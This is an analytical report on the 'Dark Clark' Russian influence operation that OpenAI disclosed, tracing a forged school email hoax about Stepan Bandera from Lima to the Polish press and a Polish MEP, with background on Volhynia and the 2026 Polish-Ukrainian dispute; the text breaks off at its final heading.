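# Political fallout of the Dark Clark influence operation in Poland, Ukraine and the European Parliament

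## The operation, and why Stepan Bandera divides Poles and Ukrainians

Dark Clark is the name OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, gave to a Russian influence operation, a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The operation worked mainly in Latin America. In May 2026, by their own account, the people running it emailed schools in Lima, the capital of Peru, from an address that imitated the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s. Articles about the events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament (MEP) responded in public. OpenAI banned the accounts and disclosed the affair on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, where it rated Dark Clark's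 reach above that of any operation it had disrupted before.

### What the operators used ChatGPT for

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia. The operators reached it through VPNs, which disguise where an internet connection comes from, and wrote to it mainly in Russian, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They used it to translate and edit, and to produce fake "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which later circulated online.

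OpenAI mostly saw the operators use ChatGPT to write reports on their activities for an unidentified superior. In most cases, the company did not see them make campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a small AI news site's summary of OpenAI's disclosure.

Much of what is known about Dark Clark comes from the operators' own reports, in which they had reason to exaggerate their success. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

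Some of their work did get noticed elsewhere. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Another fake appeared in Bolivia in May 2026, during anti-government protests. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the authorities were about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

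In OpenAI's view, AI did not add much to the operation, which closely resembled elaborate influence operations from before AI, with some of the workflows made easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators wanted a shortcut, as other people do when they use AI at work, and that the shortcut helped to get them caught (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). ChatGPT may have saved labour on the Lima school hoax, but forging an instruction from an education office takes an email account and someone who can write official Spanish, and people ran such hoaxes long before chatbots existed.

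### The Social Research Center

The most elaborate part of Dark Clark, the Social Research Center, seemed to have little to do with Ukraine. It presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its supposed head was "Mia Clark", a false identity that the operators appear to have used to control the center. OpenAI named the operation after this identity.

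The Center had real employees. The operators recruited and paid researchers in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. The evidence OpenAI saw indicates that the researchers worked in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI thinks the operators ran the Center, rather than merely watching it or working for it, because, as Johnson notes, the operators' reports discussed wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing.

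Olga Lautman, who writes a newsletter on Russian influence operations, notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the Social Research Center, many of them original research. Two months earlier, in August 2026, OpenAI had exposed an operation built around the International Burke Institute, a self-styled expert community with a street address in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Lautman writes that it published copied research and credited articles to scholars who had not written them. An editor could easily expose such a front by writing to one of the scholars, but the same check on the Center would have reached a real person who had written the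 article. OpenAI called the Center the most complex attempt at a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years.

The Lima school hoax showed none of this sophistication. As the operators described it, the hoax depended on a false email address and a forged instruction, and the Center and its staff had no role. The Center is good evidence that Dark Clark had money and patience, but we can learn very little from it about how far the Bandera story spread or whether it changed anyone's mind.

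### Who was behind it

OpenAI says the operators are in Russia but does not name a government body or intelligence service as their employer. It reports signs of a connection to Politology, also called La Compania or the Company, a network of political consultants and propagandists that grew out of the influence arm of the Wagner Group. Wagner was the mercenary force of Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman who died in August 2023.

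Part of the evidence is that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation, Johnson reports. They also claimed credit for activities that earlier investigations had linked to Politology. Lautman gives two examples from Argentina: an invented story that President Javier Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against Milei in Buenos Aires.

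Both signs could have other explanations. People look up competitors and clients as well as employers. These operators also habitually claimed other people's work, and may have done so with the Argentine items. But a subordinate would be rash to claim Politology's work in a report to Politology's own managers unless he had some part in it. The claims are therefore stronger evidence if the unknown superior belonged to Politology, but that is the point in question. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both.

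Who controls Politology is better documented. In February 2026 a group of news organisations led by Forbidden Stories, a non-profit that continues the work of murdered and threatened journalists, published an investigation based on leaked internal documents. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) recounts that the documents had reached The Continent, an African newspaper. Forbidden Stories' *Secret documents reveal Russia’s foreign influence strategy across three continents* describes 76 documents, totalling 1,431 pages and covering 2023 and 2024. The reporters concluded from them that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, had taken over Prigozhin's influence network after his death.

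The companion article, *Sixty Russian agents identified*, counts more than 60 people the network deployed in 2024, at least 17 of them veterans of Prigozhin's operations. *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026), by INPACT, a research group that took part in the investigation, puts the budget at about $750,000 a month between January and October 2024. The network sent teams to Argentina and Bolivia, according to Africanews' *Investigation Russian spy agency takes over Wagner operations in Africa* (2026). Dark Clark seems to have tried hardest to influence domestic politics in those two countries.

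These findings indicate that the SVR runs Politology, but not that Politology ran Dark Clark, so they do not establish that Russian intelligence put Bandera into Peruvian schools. The leaked papers stop in 2024, well over a year before the emails to Lima. OpenAI's evidence ties the accounts to Russia and to an interest in Politology, but does not show who paid the operators. In July 2026 INPACT found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude, a rival chatbot, for its work in the Central African Republic. Lautman points out that the investigation did not connect those subscriptions to Dark Clark.

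Some coverage has linked the campaign to Politology more firmly than OpenAI did. The Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews, in *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи в Еквадорі та Перу* (November 2026), reported that, according to the researchers, Politology conducted the campaign. The evidence supports only the conclusion that it was a Russian operation, possibly connected to Politology.

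### Bandera and the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists

According to NPR, nationalists admire Bandera for leading a drive for Ukrainian independence, while others, including people in Poland, revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Both accounts of what he and his movement did are true, and the dispute is over how to weigh one against the other.

Bandera was born in 1909 in eastern Galicia, the region around the city that Ukrainians call Lviv and Poles call Lwów. It was then part of Austria-Hungary. When the empire collapsed in 1918, Ukrainians there declared a state and lost a war over it to Poland. Poland then ruled eastern Galicia and neighbouring Volhynia until 1939. Ukrainians were the majority in the countryside of both regions. Polish governments withheld the autonomy they had promised, closed Ukrainian-language schools or made them bilingual,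 and settled Polish veterans on the land. In 2017, Coda Story reported on vandalised war memorials and found that the Ukrainian far right still resented this treatment.

The Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN) grew out of this defeat. Veterans and students founded it in 1929 to win an independent state by force, and its programme was authoritarian and ethnic nationalist. Some historians call it fascist, while others describe it as a radical nationalist movement that borrowed from fascism. Its members murdered Polish officials, and also Ukrainians who favoured compromise. Bandera ran the OUN's network in Poland from 1933. A Warsaw court sentenced him to death for his part in the 1934 murder of the interior minister, Bronisław Pieracki, then commuted the sentence to life imprisonment. He got out of prison in September 1939, when Germany and the Soviet Union destroyed the Polish state.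 The OUN split in 1940, and Bandera led the younger and more radical faction, known as the OUN-B.

That faction counted on German support. On 30 June 1941, a week after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Bandera's deputy Yaroslav Stetsko proclaimed a Ukrainian state in Lviv and promised that it would work with Hitler's Germany. OUN-B militiamen took part in the pogrom against the city's Jews in the days that followed. But the German leadership did not want a Ukrainian state. It arrested Bandera in July, confined him to Berlin and imprisoned him from September 1941, later in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. Two of his brothers died in Auschwitz. The Germans released him in September 1944, when they were losing the war and looking for allies against the Red Army. Bandera spent his last years in Munich, where a Soviet secret police agent killed him in 1959.

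### The Volhynia massacres

While the Germans held Bandera prisoner, his faction formed the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA) in Volhynia over the winter of 1942-43. In the spring of 1943 several thousand Ukrainian policemen deserted from German service and joined it, bringing weapons and training. Many of them had helped the Germans murder Volhynia's Jews the year before. The UPA fought Soviet partisans and at times the Germans, and it also began removing the Poles from Volhynia.

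OUN-B leaders expected the war to end as the previous one had, with the great powers exhausted and Poles and Ukrainians fighting over the border, and they wanted no Polish population left to support Poland's claim. Attacks on Polish settlements spread through Volhynia from February 1943. On Sunday 11 July, UPA units attacked about a hundred places and killed many people as they gathered for mass. The attackers often used axes and farm tools, burned villages, and killed women and children along with the men. In 1944 the killing moved south into eastern Galicia, where the UPA more often warned Poles to leave but still killed tens of thousands.

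Estimates of the Polish dead for 1943-45 mostly fall between 50,000 and 100,000. RUSI, a London defence think tank, gives 100,000 in a commentary on Russian disinformation, and the Polish historian Grzegorz Motyka arrives at about the same number. Ewa Siemaszko, who spent decades collecting testimony from survivors, estimates around 130,000. Ukrainian publications usually give a looser figure of tens of thousands, as the investigative outlet Texty.org.ua does in *How Russian propaganda has strained Ukrainian-Polish Relations*. An exact count is impossible because where a whole village died there was often no one left to list the dead, so historians have to extrapolate from the places they know about.

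Poles killed Ukrainians in return. Village self-defence units, the underground Home Army and Polish policemen in German service took part, and the dead included women and children. Motyka estimates that 10,000 to 15,000 Ukrainians died at Polish hands between 1943 and 1947, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 of them in Volhynia. Other estimates reach 20,000 or more. Many of these killings took place further west, inside today's Polish borders. In 1947, in Operation Vistula, Poland's communist government forced more than 140,000 Ukrainians and Lemkos, a related highland people, out of the country's south-east. The Kyiv Independent's *The only winner of the Poland-Ukraine scandal is Putin* lists the operation alongside Volhynia among the unresolved grievances between the two nations.

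What to call the killings is a political question. The Polish parliament declared them genocide in 2016. Motyka describes an ethnic cleansing that meets the definition of genocide. Volodymyr Viatrovych, who headed Ukraine's state Institute of National Memory from 2014 to 2019, has written of a Polish-Ukrainian war in which both sides committed crimes. That description fits Volhynia poorly, because even cautious estimates put Polish deaths there at more than ten times Ukrainian deaths, and most of the Poles who died were unarmed villagers. It is better supported for the districts further west in 1944 and 1945, where the two undergrounds fought something like a war and both killed civilians.

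### Bandera's own responsibility

Bandera never commanded the UPA, which carried out the Volhynia massacres, although RUSI calls him its leader, as journalists and politicians often do. Dmytro Kliachkivskyi commanded it in Volhynia in 1943, and Roman Shukhevych led the UPA as a whole from the following winter. Bandera had been in German custody for well over a year when the massacres began and remained there until after the worst of them, and historians have found no order for them from him.

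The case against Bandera rests on his conduct before his arrest and after his release. He shaped the faction that built the UPA, whose fighters called themselves Banderites. In the spring of 1941 he helped draw up the faction's wartime instructions, which treated Poles, Russians and Jews as hostile minorities and called for the elimination of those who resisted. As far as anyone has shown, he did not direct the killing, but he had spent years preparing the people who did. In fifteen years of freedom after the war, he never condemned what the fighters had done. The fairest reading seems to be that of his biographer Grzegorz Rossoliński-Liebe, a severe critic, who separates legal guilt for particular massacres from political and moral responsibility and finds Bandera answerable for the latter.

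The Russian state is still adding to the evidence about the chain of command, so that evidence needs careful handling. On 5 July 2026, six days before the anniversary of the worst attacks, Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, published material about Kliachkivskyi that included an unverified quotation about the mass killing of Poles. Pro-Russian Telegram channels spread it at once, according to Zadyraka, Pylypenko and Prysiazhniuk (2026) of the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media. The evidence for the killings themselves comes from survivors, parish records and exhumed graves, and does not depend on such documents.

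### Two national memories

Many Ukrainians who honour Bandera are thinking of the UPA's fight against Soviet rule, which continued into the early 1950s with no real chance of success. By their own count, Soviet forces killed more than 150,000 people while putting down the resistance in western Ukraine and deported some 200,000 more. Families there knew "Banderite" as the word Soviet officials used for relatives they shot or sent to Siberia. Soviet schools taught nothing about Volhynia that would have complicated these families' view of the UPA, and for decades Moscow used "Banderite" as an insult for any Ukrainian who wanted independence.

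Vladimir Putin's government revived the insult, which seems to have backfired. RUSI reports that 22% of Ukrainians had a positive view of Bandera in 2012, and 74% did in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion. Such a large change in ten years probably reflects how Ukrainians felt about Russia rather than anything new they had read about the 1940s. Few of the people who changed their minds about Bandera can have meant to endorse the murder of Polish villagers.

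Polish memory of Bandera begins with the massacres in the villages. Hundreds of thousands of Poles fled from Volhynia and Galicia or had to leave when the border moved west after the war, and their descendants live all over Poland. Under communism, Poles could not discuss the massacres freely because the places where they happened now belonged to the Soviet Union. Many families are still waiting for Ukraine to allow a search for the graves. To them, a street or a statue for Bandera in Lviv honours the man in whose name the killers acted, and the argument that he was in prison at the time sounds like an excuse.

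For a long time the two governments kept this in check. After 1989, Polish leaders of most parties treated reconciliation with Ukraine as part of Poland's own freedom. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) dates the change to about 2015. Ukraine, by then at war with Russian-backed forces in the east, began to emphasise its historical fight for independence, and that year its parliament legally recognised the OUN and the UPA as fighters for independence. At about the same time, Law and Justice, the nationalist party that won Poland's election that autumn, began to stress the role of Poles as freedom fighters and victims. Both countries were addressing their own publics, but each country's heroes conflicted with the other's account of the past. The European Parliament had already taken a position in 2010, when it deplored a Ukrainian president's decision to name Bandera a Hero of Ukraine, an award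 that a Ukrainian court later annulled.

Russian propagandists have understood for years how useful this is. RUSI argues that Moscow aggravates old grievances between Poles and Ukrainians rather than trying to make Poles like Russia, which would fail because Poles remember Soviet domination. Bandera suits that purpose because propagandists have to invent so little about him. A Polish reader who learns that a school in Lima has held an event featuring him needs no explanation of why it matters, though most people in Lima have never heard of him. The subject was already in the news in the summer of 2026, after The Kyiv Independent's *Fact check* and other coverage had followed a bitter dispute between Warsaw and Kyiv over a Ukrainian military unit whose title honoured the UPA.

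## Tracing the school hoax from Lima to a Polish MEP

Six weeks after the forged emails to schools in Lima, a Polish periodical published an article about the result. In that time the story went through teachers, users of the social network X and a Peruvian newspaper, and at some point it reached an MEP. The evidence for these steps is uneven. Some appear only in the operators' reports to their superior, OpenAI confirmed others, and a few can be seen in published articles.

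| Step | Date (2026) | Evidence that it happened | Known use of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged emails tell schools to hold events | 21 May | Operators' reports; a warning from Peru's education ministry, known third-hand | None shown |
| Schools hold events and send back photographs | After 21 May | Operators' reports; a Peruvian newspaper names one school | None |
| Posts on X credit the Ukrainian embassy | By 26 June | The newspaper quotes them | None shown |
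| Peruvian press covers the events | 26 June | Published article; OpenAI confirmed matching stories | None shown |
| Polish press covers the events | 2 July | Published article; OpenAI confirmed matching stories | None shown |
| A Polish MEP responds | Before 8 October | OpenAI confirmed it | None shown |
| Operators report their success | Unknown | OpenAI saw the reports | Writing the reports |

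At each step, an assessor has to decide whether the event happened and, separately, whether the operators caused it. OpenAI's confirmation mostly covers the first question. The later steps are the easiest to see, but they could also most easily have happened without further help from Russia.

### The forged instruction

Most details of the forged emails' contents come from BlackSeaNews. Schools received the emails on 21 May, with instructions to spend ten to fifteen minutes honouring three Ukrainian political figures as part of a "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity".

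The request was easy for schools to follow. BlackSeaNews calls the national day fictitious, but 21 May is also the United Nations' World Day for Cultural Diversity, so a head teacher who looked up the date would have found something that seemed to confirm it. The fifteen minutes would fit into a morning assembly, and a school could print the three portraits without extra funding.

Apart from the Peruvian authorities' response, the only evidence for the emails is the operators' own word. BlackSeaNews reports that the fraud came to light about two months later, after the Ukrainian embassy made an official inquiry and Peru's Ministry of Education issued a warning. The warning is better evidence than anything the operators wrote, because a ministry has little reason to warn schools about an instruction that nobody received. However, BlackSeaNews took its account from another Ukrainian site, GuildHall,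 which credited an outlet called Secpost, and details tend to change in retelling. The ministry's warning itself would be a more reliable source and may also indicate how many schools were affected.

Even a genuine warning would only show that someone had forged the emails. The evidence that Dark Clark's operators forged them is their own claim and OpenAI's judgement that the claim was true. OpenAI seems to have had few doubts, since a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes refers simply to "the Russian fake".

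ChatGPT may have helped with the Spanish, since the operators used it for translation. BlackSeaNews says they also used AI for planning and for writing Spanish-language material, but it is describing the operation as a whole. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Lautman mentions a draft of the Lima instruction among the conversations that OpenAI examined.

### The events and the photographs

Lautman writes that, according to the operators' reports, some schools followed the instructions and sent back photographs, unaware that they were dealing with Russians. She does not say how many.

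The claim that schools in Lima spent fifteen minutes on Ukrainian history is believable, partly because a much stranger version of the hoax worked in Ecuador. Forged instructions emailed to schools there told them to hold a ceremony of allegiance to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the American founder of the private military company Blackwater. BlackSeaNews reports that some schools held the ceremony. Regional media treated it as a scandal, and the education minister condemned it.

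The Ecuadorian case also makes it somewhat more likely that one group was behind both hoaxes, because forging education circulars to stage an embarrassing ceremony is an unusual method. But the operators often claimed other people's work, which weakens this evidence.

### The Peruvian article

La Razón's *Embajada de Ucrania lleva actividad cultural y educativa a colegio* (2026), published on 26 June, says that the Ukrainian embassy supported one such event at the Romeo Luna Victoria school in San Borja, a district of Lima. According to the article, the school displayed portraits of Bandera, President Volodymyr Zelensky and Symon Petliura, and teachers explained what each man had contributed to Ukrainian history. Petliura led a short-lived independent Ukraine after the First World War, and his troops murdered Jews in pogroms. The article also says that the embassy provided teaching materials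 that questioned whether Ukrainian insurgents were responsible for the "so-called" Volhynia massacre.

The article is friendly to Ukraine. It says that Ukrainians regard the three men as symbols of their identity and struggle for independence, and that the event was meant to bring the two peoples closer. It then covers the European Union's latest payment to Kyiv, of €2.8 billion, and Zelensky's recent remarks to his NATO allies. A reader in Lima would have taken it for ordinary cultural diplomacy.

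This does not quite fit the operators' description of their success. Lautman writes that the stories they claimed to have placed accused Ukraine of spreading extremist ideology in Latin America, but La Razón makes no such accusation. Other Peruvian articles may have made it, or it may have first appeared when the story reached Poland. A friendly article could have been more useful to the operators than a hostile one, because it gave an editor in Lima no reason to be suspicious and a Polish writer could cite it as the work of a newspaper with no grudge against Ukraine.

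The reporting behind it is thin. La Razón quotes two posts on X. One says that the embassy promoted the activity and that the portraits showed "heroes of Ukraine". In the other, a woman whom the newspaper describes as a Ukrainian citizen says she heard about the event from a friend who works at the school, and congratulates everyone involved. The newspaper does not give the date of the event or quote anyone from the embassy, the school or the education authorities about it.

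Bot Mutiny's account of the disclosure names no Peruvian outlet, so it doesn't establish whether La Razón's report is one of the stories OpenAI had in mind. The connection comes from Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026), an analysis by INFO OPS Polska, a Polish foundation that monitors disinformation. It presents a Polish article about the Romeo Luna Victoria school as part of how the operation reached Poland, and says that the article's author relied on Peruvian press reports. La Razón's report has the same school and the same three portraits, so it very probably carried the operators' story.

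It is still unclear how the story got into the newspaper. The operators may have pitched it to an editor, or someone in the newsroom may have seen the posts on X. It would be wrong to call the article a planted story until someone has shown that the operators pitched it.

The file name of the photograph published with the article indicates that someone sent it by WhatsApp on the afternoon of 25 June, the day before publication. This means little by itself, because La Razón's images of its own front page have the same kind of file name. But the operators said that schools had sent them photographs. If staff at Romeo Luna Victoria took this picture and sent it only to the forged address, the newspaper can only have got it through the operators. The school could settle this by saying who took the picture and where they sent it.

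### How the embassy came into the story

The forged emails purported to come from a Peruvian education office, but the newspaper presented the Ukrainian embassy as the event's main promoter. The hoax depended on this change. A Lima school honouring Bandera on a local official's instructions would have been a curiosity, but the embassy's supposed involvement made the event look like Ukrainian state policy.

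The posts on X seem to have caused the change. La Razón cites one of them for the claim that the embassy promoted the activity, and it credits the account of the embassy's teaching materials to social media posts by unnamed "organisers". The emails may also have mentioned the embassy, although no published description of them says so. Whoever wrote the posts therefore supplied the most damaging part of the story. They could have been operators, people the operators had misled, or teachers who were confused about who had asked for the event.

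The detail about Volhynia is odder. A dispute over who killed Polish villagers in 1943 was irrelevant to a fifteen-minute lesson for Peruvian pupils about three foreigners, but to a Polish reader it would be the most offensive part of the article. The descriptions of the emails do not mention Volhynia. It may have entered the story only in June, when, as The Kyiv Independent reported, Warsaw and Kyiv were already in a serious dispute over the UPA. That would suggest that somebody was adapting the story for Poland. Alternatively, the forged instruction may have come with an attachment that no one has described.

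The embassy's only reported reaction is an official inquiry to the Peruvian authorities, which BlackSeaNews mentions but does not quote. The inquiry is fairly good evidence that the embassy's diplomats did not organise the event, since they would hardly have needed to ask about it if they had. They may have learned of the hoax from the newspaper, whose headline named the embassy.

### The Polish article

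On 2 July, six days after La Razón's report, the nationalist periodical *Myśl Polska* published an article by Mateusz Piskorski, a former member of the Polish parliament known for his pro-Russian views. In the article, whose title translates as "Zelensky as Bandera's successor", Piskorski described the event in San Borja and accused Ukrainian diplomacy of promoting a nationalist view of Ukraine's history, according to Disinfo Digest.

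The friendly article from Lima already contained the two details he needed to accuse Kyiv. The embassy's supposed involvement let him blame Ukrainian diplomacy rather than a school, and the row of portraits placed Zelensky next to Bandera, the comparison in his title.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI referred to other matching stories in the Polish press, some of which included the MEP's reaction. Bot Mutiny does not name the outlets, which matters because a story confined to periodicals whose readers already distrusted Ukraine would have changed fewer minds than one in a large daily newspaper.

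It is unclear how a local item from Lima reached Piskorski, a Polish writer, within a week. The operators claimed that they had placed the Polish stories too, so they or an intermediary may have sent it to him. But he could have found it without their help. The dispute over the UPA was at its height, people who write about Bandera look for mentions of him, and a search for his name in Spanish would have turned up the article. OpenAI confirmed that the stories appeared, which is consistent with either explanation.

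There is also no sign that ChatGPT wrote any of the articles. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed an Iranian operation whose operators had used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors under seven false names. Bot Mutiny and Antoniuk both describe that work in some detail but report nothing similar about the Lima story. The Russian operators could have used another chatbot or none, so the contrast is suggestive but not conclusive.

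### The MEP's response

Accounts of OpenAI's disclosure differ slightly about the MEP. Bot Mutiny says some of the stories included a reaction from a Polish member, while Lautman writes that one of the articles prompted a response. If the reaction was part of the story from the start, a journalist may have called the MEP for comment, and he did not take up the story on his own initiative. If he spoke out after reading the article, the story had a more independent effect on him. Bot Mutiny follows OpenAI's wording more closely, so its version is safer to use.

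Neither account gives the member's name, party or parliamentary group, but Disinfo Digest names Grzegorz Braun alongside Piskorski in the headline of its analysis of how the operation reached Poland. Braun is an MEP, so he is very probably the member OpenAI meant. He leads the Confederation of the Polish Crown, a far-right party that was already preparing for parliamentary elections that summer. On 31 July, *Mundurowi na listach KKP Grzegorza Brauna. Włoski akcent na konferencji* (Grzymowicz, 2026) reported that the party would include people from the army, police, fire service and border guard on its lists in every constituency.

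We have not found the text or date of Braun's response. Without the text, we cannot tell whether he demanded action over the supposed lesson, attacked the Ukrainian embassy or just passed the story on. The best place to look is the Polish articles that included his response.

The form of the response matters as well, because members of the European Parliament can speak in several ways that carry very different weight:

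- A post on social media or a comment to a journalist has no formal status. No institution has to reply or even take note of it.
- A speech in the chamber goes into the Parliament's official record. It still obliges nobody to act, and members regularly use short speeches to address voters at home.
- A written question to the European Commission requires an answer. The EU treaties oblige the Commission to reply to members' questions, normally within six weeks under the Parliament's rules, and the Parliament publishes both the question and the answer. A single member can submit one without anyone else's support.
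- A resolution states the position of the Parliament as a whole and needs a majority of the votes cast. Even then it does not usually bind the Commission or any government.

Neither Bot Mutiny's nor Lautman's account suggests that the Lima event led to a written question in the European Parliament. A question would have been a real gain for the operators, since it would have put their invention into an EU record and forced officials to spend time on it. A reaction included in a news story sounds like a comment or a quoted post, which any of the Parliament's 720 members can make on any subject. Unless a question or speech turns up, an assessor should treat the response as one politician's public remark, not as an action of the Parliament.

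### Repeating the story and knowing where it came from

An MEP who responds to a false story may not know that it is false or that Russians made it. Piskorski's article appeared on 2 July, before the fraud was public. The fraud came to light around the second half of July, according to BlackSeaNews's dates. Anyone who looked into the story before then would have found a friendly report in a Lima newspaper that credited the Ukrainian embassy.

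Repeating the story without checking it was still irresponsible. A call or an email to the embassy would probably have been enough to cast doubt on it, and an accusation against a country's diplomats is a good reason to contact them. But failing to check is different from cooperating with a Russian operation, and the published accounts contain no evidence that either Piskorski or Braun cooperated with one. Their political views do not settle the question, because people who already believe that Kyiv glorifies Bandera will repeat a story like this without any encouragement from Moscow, which makes them useful to a covert operation.

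Evidence of an author's knowledge might instead consist of messages or payments between the operators and the author, or of details in a Polish article that had not yet appeared in public. Payments are worth looking for because Lautman notes that Politology paid local media to publish stories. However, Dark Clark's link to that network is unproven, and Lautman does not report that anyone paid for the articles about Lima.

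The missing date of Braun's response matters because he could not have known about the forgery from public sources in early July, but could have in August. Even then, a Polish politician could easily have missed a warning from a Peruvian ministry. Repeating the story innocently would have been much harder after OpenAI's disclosure on 8 October, but his response had already appeared in print by then.

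### Discounting the operators' reports

The operators overstated their results and, according to BlackSeaNews, also asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could present as their own work. The false stories they took credit for included a tale about the sale of a Brazilian influencer to Ukraine and rumours in Bolivia of limits on cash withdrawals. Their superior presumably could not check much of what happened in Lima or La Paz, so exaggerating carried little risk.

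If people claim credit for successes whether or not they had a part in them, the claim alone is almost worthless as evidence. The best support for it is a draft, such as the scripts for fake audio recordings that the operators wrote with ChatGPT. When OpenAI can see a script in an account before the recording appears in public, it does not need to rely on anyone's report. No such draft has come to light for the Lima school hoax.

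A fact-check is weaker support because it can prove that a video existed and was false, but not who made it. In March, the Ecuadorian fact-checkers Lupa Media exposed a TikTok video which claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit its citizens to fight for Ukraine. Johnson lists this among the fact-checks that OpenAI cited as apparent responses to Dark Clark's propaganda, but it doesn't show who made the video. The Peruvian ministry's warning has the same limitation.

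The date of the operators' report could help a great deal in establishing whether they carried out the Lima hoax. Until the second half of July, the public version was that the embassy had promoted the event. The operators instead reported that they had impersonated an education office. If they wrote that in ChatGPT before the ministry's warning, they knew something outsiders did not, which would make a very strong case that they sent the emails. If they wrote it afterwards, they could have copied it from the news. OpenAI has the conversations and should know when they took place, but the accounts of its disclosure do not give the dates.

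In the meantime, the operators' account of the forged emails should be discounted least, because it is specific, it agrees with the ministry's reported warning, and OpenAI accepted it. Their claim that schools complied should be discounted somewhat more, especially the number of schools, because people reporting to their superiors are more likely to overstate results than understate them. La Razón names one school, so an assessor should count only that one until others can be identified.

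The operators' claim to have placed the articles deserves the most doubt. Anyone who later searched for Bandera and Lima could have found Piskorski's article and added it to a list of achievements, and the operators asked ChatGPT to do that kind of search. Their reports on the MEP's response call for similar caution. If the MEP was Braun, the hoax gave him something to react to, but the reports are not evidence that the operators reached him or planned to.

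## Separating the hoax's effect from the dispute already under way

By the time *Myśl Polska* wrote about the school in San Borja, Poland's president had taken back the country's highest honour from Volodymyr Zelensky, Zelensky had refused to give way, and Polish MEPs were trying to have the UPA debated in the European Parliament. OpenAI concluded, as quoted by NPR, that the hoax "both fed on, and fed into, historical tensions" between Ukrainians and Poles. It plainly drew on those tensions, but how much it added to them is harder to say, because "fed into" could mean anything from one more hostile article to a real change in relations between the two governments. Much of this can be settled from the dates, since the article appeared too late to have started the dispute.

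### The dispute before May 2026

For years the hardest practical question was whether Polish researchers could search for and exhume the dead in Ukraine. After a UPA monument was taken down in the Polish village of Hruszowice in 2017, Ukraine responded by blocking this work. In November 2024 the two foreign ministers, Radosław Sikorski and Andrii Sybiha, announced that no obstacles to it remained. The following spring a Polish-Ukrainian team recovered the remains of at least 42 people at Puźniki, a Polish village in today's Ternopil region that the UPA attacked in 1945. Their funeral took place there in September 2025.

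New disputes arose the same year. In June 2025 the lower house of the Polish parliament voted to make 11 July a day of remembrance for the victims of what the law calls genocide by the OUN and UPA. Ukraine's foreign ministry objected that the decision went against good-neighbourly relations. In August a concertgoer in Warsaw held up the UPA's red and black flag. After disorder at the concert, the government moved to expel 63 foreigners, most of them Ukrainians.

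Karol Nawrocki, a historian whom Law and Justice had backed for president, took office that month. On 25 August he vetoed a bill on support for Ukrainian refugees and proposed that the criminal code treat Bandera's symbols like Nazi and communist ones.

There were also public acts of hostility toward Ukraine. European Pravda's *Ukrainian flag torn down for the fifth time from consulate building* (2025) reports that in October someone tore the flag off Ukraine's honorary consulate in Przemyśl, near the border. The Ukrainian ambassador, Vasyl Bodnar, counted at least five such incidents there that year and blamed them on a wave of hatred on social media. A month earlier, someone had cut down a cross at a Ukrainian church in Poland. Polish fans also held up a banner reading "We remember Volhynia" at a football match between Shakhtar and Legia Warsaw in Kraków, which Bodnar called a provocation.

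All of this happened at least six months before anyone emailed a school in Lima.

### The military unit and the revoked honour

The main dispute of 2026 began on 26 May, when Zelensky issued a decree naming a unit of Ukraine's Special Operations Forces after the "Heroes of the UPA".

In mid-June Nawrocki was still waiting for Kyiv to correct what he regarded as its mistake, according to KP.UA's *Президент Польщі скаржиться на Україну за кордоном та порушує тему УПА* (2026). Polish media responded sooner. On 8 June the conservative channel wPolsce24 broadcast a documentary on the "sinister legacy" of the UPA, which wPolityce's *To trzeba zobaczyć! Mocny reportaż wPolsce24 "W cieniu Bandery"* (2026) advertised as the channel's answer to the Ukrainian authorities. In *Z Banderą na sztandarach*, a commentary for the Catholic weekly *Gość Niedzielny*, Grajewski (2026) called the row the last moment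 to speak plainly to Ukraine's political elites.

On 19 June Nawrocki announced that he would strip Zelensky of the Order of the White Eagle, which his predecessor Andrzej Duda had awarded in 2023. He explained the decision in a 13-minute address on social media, saying that for most Poles the UPA remains "a formation responsible for cruel crimes against the citizens of the Polish Republic" (Ciobanu, 2026, *Polish president strips Zelenskyy of honor over naming of army unit*). He had first consulted the order's governing chapter, according to wPolityce's *Jest decyzja prezydenta Nawrockiego ws. orderu dla Zełenskiego* (2026).

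Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, called Nawrocki's decision to strip Zelensky of the Order of the White Eagle a gift to the aggressor in Moscow (UNN, *В ОП отреагировали на лишение Навроцким Зеленского ордена Белого Орла*). On 21 June Zelensky said he would not withdraw the title "Heroes of the UPA" from the Ukrainian military unit (UNN, *Зеленський відмовився скасовувати назву "Героїв УПА" для підрозділу ЗСУ*).

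### The European Parliament and Lviv

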